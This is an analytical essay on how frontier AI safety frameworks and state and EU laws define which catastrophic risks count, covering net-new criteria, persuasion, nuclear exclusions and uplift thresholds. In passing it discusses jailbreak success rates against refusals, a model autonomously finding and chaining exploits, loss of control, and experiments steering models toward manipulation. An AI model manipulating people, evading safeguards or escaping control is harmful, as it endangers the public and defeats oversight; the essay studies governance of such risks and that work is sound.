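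Meta did weaken some of its commitments. It has replaced the explicit limit on access to a small number of experts, or to a core research team, with unspecified "heightened access controls". The old measures also gave staff a clearer default when they were unsure, because "do not release" is clearer than "deploy with mitigations". The table allows development of a Critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", whereas the accompanying text requires a reduction to Moderate or lower. Meta should have used the stricter wording in both places.

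How much protection the new rules give depends on what Meta accepts as a sufficient mitigation. For biology, Meta offers an illustrative criterion based on BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards. At the 40% minimum, someone using those methods would get a harmful answer within three attempts 94% of the time if refusals varied at random from one attempt to the next. Real refusals are less random, since a model may refuse some questions every time, and Meta says it may raise the figures for more dangerous models. Even so, a model that gives harmful answers to 60% of these requests under attack may still be a material factor.

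Meta's test for cyberattacks is more cautious. Meta first gives the model ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. This is a low bar, because a model that succeeds in only 13% of single attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. In the harder tests, a model can reach High by completing one attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off standard alarms, or by exploiting a critical flaw in popular software.

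None of these steps has a control group. Meta compares the model with human experts or a fixed score, so a rival's equally capable model does not affect the result. In practice, the two-model problem disappears for cyberattacks because Meta no longer measures marginal uplift there.

### Which criticisms the revision answers

The Center for AI Policy complained that the 2025 framework covered only misuse by people, and Meta responded by adding loss of control. The group also objected that Meta would act only if a model had *all* of the capabilities needed for a scenario, so a model that helped with one important step would not trigger a response. Meta has largely fixed this as well. One of its harder cyberattack tests is now whether the model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back.

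Forum commentators thought the targets in Meta's 2025 cyberattack outcomes were too well defended. Meta had specified a fully patched company network protected by the best current practices. The 2026 scenario covers an environment with security "typical for that class", which is a much easier target. But the break-in must now also lead to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so a model that can steal modest sums from ordinary companies may still not qualify.

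High and Critical mostly no longer overlap, because they now differ mainly in when the danger arises. A High model is dangerous if Meta deploys it, while a model can be Critical because developing it further is dangerous. The remaining "uniquely enable" condition still causes some confusion between the levels, but this matters little because the same deployment rule applies to both.

Two of the 2025 objections still stand. A model that would uniquely enable a scenario is Critical on that ground only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta can avoid the rating by proposing a narrower deployment, such as a closed service instead of a public download. That may be a good way to reduce the risk, but it makes the rating depend on the deployment plan as well as the model. It also conflicts with Meta's statement that it rates models before mitigation.

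The other objection is that the control group in uplift studies can still use existing AI models. If staff decide whether a model is a material factor by running such a study against an equally capable rival, they will find no contribution, and the new standard will lead to the same result as the old one. Meta could prevent this by excluding general-purpose AI from the baseline, as it does in its net-new criterion.

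The Center for AI Policy's broadest complaint was that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its own framework. Meta has since named the two executives who assign the ratings, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, and promised to publish the reasons for the ratings with each major release. These changes give outsiders more to examine but no power to overrule a rating.

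### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it significantly increases risk along existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it introduces a qualitatively new threat vector. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment and for a Critical model during development.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
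| Cyberattacks | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| AI self-improvement | Works like a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

Some threats at the Critical level are not new in kind. Regulated pathogens are already known, and well-funded teams already look for unknown flaws in hardened systems. In both cases, a machine doing the work alone would be unprecedented. OpenAI seems to treat that as a new threat vector because it removes the need for skilled people, whose scarcity has limited such attacks.

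A model can also be Critical without being High. One that helped experts design a new pathogen but was useless to beginners would meet the Critical condition for biology but not the High one. This shouldn't cause trouble as long as OpenAI tests for both separately.

The High level applies to existing routes to harm, but it is compatible with the net-new criterion because that criterion applies to outcomes. Frequent attacks by novices would be a new outcome even if they used a known pathogen. OpenAI describes the risk at the High level for biology as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors with known agents.

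The fit is looser for cyberattacks. OpenAI worries that automation could increase the volume of existing kinds of attack, and a larger volume counts as a new outcome only at a scale that attackers cannot reach today. OpenAI's severity criterion suggests such a scale, but the High threshold itself gives no figure. A model reaches it by removing a bottleneck, which could happen while damage on that scale was still far off.

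That mismatch makes OpenAI act early, which is better than applying the net-new idea strictly at every level. Only the Critical level would then remain, and a model that taught thousands of novices to make known weapons would cross no threshold. An early level is also useful in the self-improvement category. OpenAI says it needs to have made significant progress on safety research and security by the time a model reaches High, because a Critical model could exceed its ability to oversee it.

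The placement of the cyberattack threshold also matters because High capability in that category is the only High rating that requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI deploys it widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". It also objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which it said left the framework without much of a commitment.

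OpenAI applied both levels in 2026. It first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February, and it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor. Experts then had Astra look for flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

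A browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from a few hard targets to meet its own wording. Risking an overgeneralisation was better than waiting for proof.

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training, strengthened its protections and concluded that they were sufficient for release, with tighter limits on the most advanced hacking abilities. In practice, OpenAI, much like Meta, may now continue with a Critical model once it judges its safeguards strong enough. Because the 2025 framework did not set out the Critical standard, OpenAI had to decide what was strong enough when it already had a model to release.

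## Which criterion excluded persuasion and nuclear risk

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and both OpenAI and Meta keep nuclear weapons outside the set of risks they fully cover. Neither company cited the net-new test as the reason, though propaganda and nuclear weapons are much older than language models and might seem to fail it.

A reader can check such a guess by listing all of the company's criteria, matching the reason it gave to one of them, and then seeing whether the harm would have passed the net-new test on the evidence. The answer affects what critics must show to get the decision reversed. If the company rejected a harm because people could already cause it, evidence that AI makes the harm much easier to cause or much larger should change its mind. If it rejected the harm as too mild, critics have to show greater damage or argue for a different definition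 of damage.

### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in late 2023, had four tracked categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and a combined category for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The April 2025 version removed persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories. The table matches that version's explanations for these changes to its five criteria.

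| Criterion | What OpenAI wrote about persuasion | What OpenAI wrote about nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Nothing | Builders face physical barriers, such as access to fissile material |
| Measurable | Nothing | Nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting |
| Severe | The framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm | Likely to be "of substantially greater severity", presumably than radiological weapons |
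| Net new | Nothing | Nothing |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Nothing directly | Nothing |

OpenAI wrote that its framework concerns risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The first phrase points to severity. The second could refer to any of the five criteria, and OpenAI didn't specify which. In the same notes, it used the term "net new" when explaining why it tracks AI self-improvement separately, but it did not say that persuasion risks were not net new.

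OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentioned its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a body that sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. The need for societal solutions isn't one of the five criteria, although it comes close to a claim that society can remedy the harm.

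Severity is therefore the best-supported explanation, and it depends heavily on OpenAI's definition of harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Under that definition, a stolen election would count only if someone could trace thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses to it, and years of public deception might never count.

### Objections and OpenAI's answer

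*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported reactions the day after the change. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at several policy institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies shifting their standards by giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it.

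OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would manage the risk from persuasion by other means: the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. An AI safety researcher who did not work for OpenAI, and who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought this was reasonable, saying that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than a weapons attack.

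That defence rests on measurability, and OpenAI has since moved towards it. Its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal duties, does list harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. The framework sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation. OpenAI explains that its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

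Monitoring can show things that a test can't, such as a hundred accounts pushing the same message. But a company can do both, and it can monitor only the models that run on its own servers. The argument also leaves Bogen's concern unanswered, since a company that stops pre-release testing won't know how persuasive its next model is until people are using it.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

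On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework as a Critical Capability Level, its term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. A representative told reporters that the company had developed new evaluations for manipulation, some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

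The current wording is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" when people talk to it in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change considerably. The threshold includes no figure for "substantially" and no list of the contexts.

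A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. Google therefore uses this comparison to decide whether a model reaches the threshold, not whether to cover the risk. If testing shows that a model adds little to what human propagandists do, Google can rate it below the level.

Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for models at this level, reasoning that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI and Meta require a harm to be immediate or irremediable, so under their rules the same two points would justify excluding manipulation altogether.

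In the method Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers record participants' attitudes and then randomly assign them to a baseline without AI, a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model without explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour. They track both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

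### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The best public evidence on whether AI persuasion is new comes from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against increasingly skilled people. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work.

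In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The tournament performers, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, while the ordinary workers could win only £10. The debaters also chose the proposals and had about eight paid hours to research them.

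| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

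Forty-three of the debaters came back after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers made the AI write about 50 words per message and take about a minute and a half over each, as the debaters did, its lead disappeared.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

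### What the experiments show about novelty

The study's human arms approximate a world without AI fairly well, and no individual human persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. An outcome described as "moving a stranger's opinion by 13 points in one short text conversation" therefore looks new. If OpenAI had rejected persuasion because skilled people already do it just as well, this study would be strong evidence against that decision.

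The baseline has a weakness, though, because participants couldn't copy and paste. This kept AI-written text out of the human arms but also stopped people from using prepared answers. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers did not limit it, compared with about 12 when they did. A campaign in 2021 could have given its staff good paragraphs to paste, which might have closed some of the gap.

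As with fraud, novelty also depends on who the actor is and what they can spend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people vote in an election and the margin is 100,000 votes, so about 50,000 people would have to switch sides to change the result. If one in 20 people switches after a conversation with an AI and one in 40 after a conversation with a person, the AI would need a million conversations and human persuaders would need two million. At 14 minutes each, the human conversations would take about 467,000 hours and cost £5.6 million at the £12 an hour that the ordinary persuaders earned. About 2,900 people could do it in four 40-hour weeks. Swinging this election would not be net new for a rich party, but it probably would be for a group with ten members and £50,000.

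### What they leave open about severity

The study measures an ability that someone might misuse, since changing people's views on British policy or their gifts to a children's charity is not itself a harm. Whether misuse could be severe depends first on how long the effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, and found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

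Fading effects matter less if people are persuaded just before a vote, because the result stands even if they later change their minds back. Reaching enough voters may be the larger obstacle. The participants were paid volunteers, and in the hypothetical election one voter in ten would have to spend 14 minutes with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

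Other findings are more worrying. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants largely could not tell when a persuader gave them false information. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That casts doubt, at least for text, on OpenAI's hope that society can solve much of the problem by recording where content comes from.

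The study does not link persuasion to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it does not refute OpenAI's severity argument. Critics would do better to challenge the definition of severe harm, for instance by asking why it leaves out damage to democratic institutions. They could also argue that persuasion might meet the economic half of the definition, since a persuasive model could help with fraud. OpenAI does not exclude persuasion entirely, because one of its Research Categories covers models that could carry out a long attack by themselves, including tricking people where the attack requires it.

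The measurability argument is weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that researchers can compare a model with human persuaders in a controlled experiment, and a company could run a similar one before release. But OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a change of opinion after 14 minutes tracks that potential only loosely.

### Nuclear weapons and the bottleneck argument

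OpenAI and Meta treat nuclear weapons as an area for further research. OpenAI notes that basic information about weapon design is public but says that building a working weapon requires extensive, classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. Meta added nuclear and radiological risks to its framework in 2026 as an "emerging" area, without a threshold. It wrote that access to materials, not expert information from a model, is "a strong bottleneck to nuclear risk".

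This is an argument that people will still fail with AI's help, whereas a novelty argument is that they already succeed without it. Both lead to the conclusion that a model changes little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises the success rate at one task from 60% to 61% and at another from one in a million to two in a million. A company might dismiss the first increase because the harm is not new, and the second because some other obstacle stops almost everyone.

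A small group with a working atomic bomb would clearly be a new outcome, as well as a severe and irremediable one. It is harder to show that the scenario meets the other two criteria, plausibility and measurability. Plausibility requires someone to trace how AI would make the harm possible, and measurement is difficult because much of the necessary knowledge is secret.

A novelty argument weakens as AI overtakes the people it is compared with, as it did in the persuasion experiments, while a bottleneck argument weakens when an attacker gets past the bottleneck in some other way. If a government already has fissile material, or a group has stolen some, Meta's reason no longer applies, and help with weapon design could matter a great deal.

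The fact that nuclear expertise is classified is a poor reason to think the risk is low. If a lack of expertise stops people, a model that supplied it would remove the obstacle. OpenAI mostly uses the point more convincingly, to explain why it can't study the risk properly by itself. It says it will prioritise research on nuclear risks, trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model could meaningfully help.

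The bottleneck is much weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't need fissile material. A better reason to give them less attention is that a radiological weapon would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear one. OpenAI seems to reason this way, putting nuclear research first because nuclear risks are likely to be much more severe. Meta gives no separate reason for setting radiological weapons aside.

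Google groups nuclear and radiological threats with chemical and biological ones. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. If the difficulty of getting materials stops such people, a model should stay below the threshold for nuclear weapons, and Google would still have a rule in place if that changed.

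### Where the excluded harms go

Most developers also leave out many other harms. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, few frameworks include harms such as discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Both existed long before AI, so they would fail a net-new test if described broadly, though they could pass if described more narrowly. For example, no group of biased managers could wrongly reject millions of job applicants in a week, as an AI system could. This harm would still probably fail OpenAI's severity test, and harms of this kind tend to build up gradually, which counts against them under Meta's fourth criterion.

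Meta says that some catastrophic harms may not meet all four of its criteria, for example because they "unfold gradually" or people can partly remedy them. Neither example concerns novelty. Meta says it deals with these harms through other safety and integrity processes, and OpenAI likewise says that its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity bar.

These other processes may be good ones. Meta requires a risk review for every new launch, and its staff may consider factors outside the framework when they decide whether to deploy a model. But the framework doesn't specify how much discrimination or exploitation would lead Meta to hold a model back, and the reports it promises on each major release concern the framework's risks. Meta publishes both a threshold and results for biological weapons, so outsiders can compare them, but the framework has no threshold for discrimination.

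## How laws exclude risks that exist without AI

A company that writes its own framework also defines which harms count as new. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now written their own definitions, and the developers they cover must address harms as the law describes them. None of these laws uses the term "net new", but each excludes some of what people or weaker tools can already do.

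### California's exclusion for public information

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". They set their own risk thresholds, and the law does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the framework must cover and which incidents the company must report.

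A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user.

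The legislature did not define "materially contribute". Like the standard Meta adopted in 2026, the phrase probably covers a model even if an equally capable rival exists.

SB 53 excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if that information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion applies to information, whereas net new applies to outcomes, so one test can exclude a risk that the other includes. The table assumes that the harm is large enough and meets every other condition.

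| | The information is public in a similar form | The information is not public in a similar form |
|---|---|---|
| People can already cause the outcome without AI | Not net new; excluded in California | Not net new; covered in California |
| Nobody can cause the outcome without AI | Net new; excluded in California | Net new; covered in California |

The top right cell could include a model that works out an unpublished way to make an old nerve agent. Governments and terrorists made nerve agents long before language models existed, so a company that described the outcome broadly could reject it as not new, but SB 53's definition covers it. The bottom left cell could include a model that gives a page from a chemistry textbook to thousands of people who would never have opened the book. If this led to more attacks than anyone could otherwise have caused, the outcome would be net new, but SB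 53 would exclude the risk because the page is public.

The exclusion covers only information, so it has little effect on the other two kinds of conduct. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital network by itself, using a method that security websites explain. The published explanation does not exempt the developer, because the risk comes from the model's actions.

SB 53's exclusion also doesn't count foundation models as sources. The law defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability, with no minimum size, so a developer can't defend an answer on the ground that another company's chatbot, or a small model that anyone can download, would have given the same one. This is stricter than a baseline like Microsoft's, which includes AI models already available. The exclusion has no cutoff date, though, so it grows each time a person publishes another dangerous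 protocol. The wording also leaves unclear how to treat web pages that people wrote with a chatbot's help. A developer would call the website the source, while a prosecutor might say the source was a foundation model.

SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also excluded harm from information that people could get elsewhere, so the idea is older than the companies' net-new criteria.

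### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same causation wording and public information exclusion as SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Forum considered a narrower standard. The difference could be large. A model that raises the chance of an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 makes a material contribution by most people's standards, but an attack would still not be a probable consequence of releasing it.

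New York's amended RAISE Act covers more risks than the original but has lower maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut them by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois followed with SB 315, signed by its governor on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, also uses "materially contribute". The engrossed bill, an earlier version, excludes public information in the same words as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

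| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" |
| Public information | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The laws differ more in who can examine a developer's reading of the definition. New York lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, which could explain "substantially similar". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish. An auditor may therefore be the first outsider to see why a company decided that some dangerous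 information was already public.

New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A developer could blame the attacker, a library or perhaps a competitor's model. The provision allows this argument but doesn't require a court to accept it.

### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress had not replaced these state laws by early December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement claiming that federal rules can override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State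 AI* (2026) notes that neither the order nor the statement is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to set state laws aside.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, is the nearest thing to a federal law. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed a softer rule to preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office had not released the full text of her proposal.

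Under that softer rule, the definition of risk could decide which laws survive. A federal definition that covered only new outcomes but did not exclude public information would be narrower than California's in one respect and broader in another, and someone would have to decide which law protects people more. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress.

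### Europe's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on matters such as health, security and fundamental rights.

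"Specific to" is ambiguous. Read strictly, it makes a risk systemic only if the risk would not exist without high-impact capabilities. That is close to a net-new test and would exclude most chemical attacks. Read more loosely, it covers whatever those capabilities add to an older risk. The word "match" does settle the case of two equally advanced models, since each has high-impact capabilities whether or not the other exists.

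The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the definition into a procedure. Companies can choose to sign the Code as a way of complying with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They evidently preferred the looser reading, because their description of weapons risks includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". Barriers can be lowered only if they already exist, and some people have presumably got past them without AI.

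In the open-ended part of risk identification, signatories list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which are systemic by considering the nature and possible causes of each. The suggested examples include discrimination, child sexual abuse material and damage to democratic processes, which few company frameworks cover. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of treating a risk as systemic, but neither is required. OpenAI and Meta, by contrast, include a harm only if it is immediate or irremediable. Still, each signatory makes the final judgement itself and could reject a pre-existing harm by reading "specific" strictly.

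It can't do that with four risks, which every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

For each of these four risks, the company must write scenarios, evaluate the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company may use other criteria instead of tiers only for other systemic risks, and only if tiers don't suit them.

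A company can still compare its model with a world without AI later, when it decides which tier the model belongs in. The Code lists uplift studies among acceptable methods and suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market, but it doesn't specify a baseline, so two signatories could put equally capable models in different tiers.

### Comparison with models already judged safe

The Code allows companies to do less work on a model that resembles an earlier one. The earlier model, called a safe reference model, must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The company must also know enough about the reference model. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, but for a rival's model only if the company has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters.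 Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it creates no materially different scenario, scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The company can then skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access to the model, but it must justify the comparison to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

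This is a better design than a competitor clause. A careless rival's model can't serve as the reference if there is good reason to think its risks are unacceptable, and a company that knows its rival only from press releases can't make the comparison. The weakness is the date cutoff, because OpenAI's o3 was on the EU market before July 2025 and so meets the first condition without having gone through the Code's assessment. Only the condition about other good reasons for concern then guards against using an unsafe model as the reference.

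The Code's security rules are more lenient. They don't require a company to protect a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download. A model that only equals the best downloadable one is not exempt.

### A plan assembled from public facts

These laws are hardest to apply to a model that organizes public facts without adding new ones. Suppose the 30 steps for making and releasing a poisonous chemical are scattered across public documents, some of which contradict one another. If each choice is independent, a novice who chooses the right version of a step 90% of the time gets all 30 right about 4% of the time, while a model that chooses correctly 99% of the time does so about 74% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how better selection alone could make success about 17 times as likely.

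Under California's law, the developer would argue that the risk is excluded because every fact in the plan was public. The other side would reply that the exclusion requires the information to be accessible in a substantially similar form. Thirty contradictory documents are not similar in form to one correct plan, and the words about form would have no effect if public facts were enough. The law also refers to "a source" in the singular, but this is a weaker argument because courts often read the singular as including the plural.

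The second argument seems better. A published protocol repeated word for word is plainly excluded, and a summary of it probably is too. A plan that resolves contradictions among 30 documents probably isn't excluded, and advice on why a particular user's experiment failed almost certainly isn't, since nobody has published it. Choosing between conflicting sources is also much of what an expert does, so such a plan would help to show that the model gave "expert-level assistance". But the line between a good summary and a new plan is unclear, and a court would have to draw it. The New York and Illinois laws use the same words, so the same question arises there, though New York's office could answer it by rule before any court does.

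A developer may have to be the first to decide whether a model's output was similar enough to public sources to fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and it may have to decide quickly. Companies must report harm from a catastrophic risk as an incident. If someone used a plan from the model to seriously injure 60 people, the company would have 15 days to decide in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois.

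In the EU, a signatory to the Code doesn't need to decide whether the risk is specific to its model, because chemical weapons are on the list of four. It would then assess how much the model lowers the barrier. A developer that has not signed could still argue that the risk falls outside the Act. On the looser reading of "specific", whether it does would depend on which models can write the plan. If only the most advanced models can resolve the contradictions, the risk comes from high-impact capabilities. If a small model from three years ago can resolve them equally well, the developer can reasonably argue that the risk doesn't come from those capabilities.

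Evidence about an older model could help a developer's argument in the EU, but the same argument would fail in California, because the older model is itself a foundation model and so can't count as a public source. In the EU, the AI Office would decide first, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

### Where OpenAI's own test is narrower than the law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In it, OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The table shows how the definitions differ.

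| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Significant impact on the EU market |
| Existing harms | Excluded unless net new | Covered, except for public information | Covered for the four listed risks |
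| Nuclear weapons | Research only | Covered | Always assessed |
| Persuasion | Not covered | Not listed | Always assessed |

A gas attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would fall far below OpenAI's severity threshold, and OpenAI might not consider it new. It could still be a catastrophic risk under California law. OpenAI's legal framework fills most of this gap, although its definition mentions "50 fatalities" and omits serious injuries. OpenAI should correct the omission, though it probably has no effect because the framework also commits OpenAI to covering catastrophic risks as California defines them.

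The treatment of weapons is a more serious difference. OpenAI divides models into three tiers. Its examples for the lowest tier include a model that "aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains" and one that gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. An example for the second tier is a model that gives accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals. The plan from 30 documents fits descriptions in both tiers. If OpenAI's staff put the model in the lowest tier, it would be below the company's High level, which uses the same 2021 baseline and the same wording as the second tier. Yet the plan could contribute materially to an attack, and its form might be new enough to fall outside California's exclusion.

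OpenAI's tiers for weapons also cover only biological and chemical threats, although the EU category includes nuclear and radiological ones. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires tiers for all four listed risks. These gaps do not prove that OpenAI is breaking the Code, because the published document is a summary and the full version, which the AI Office is entitled to, may contain more.

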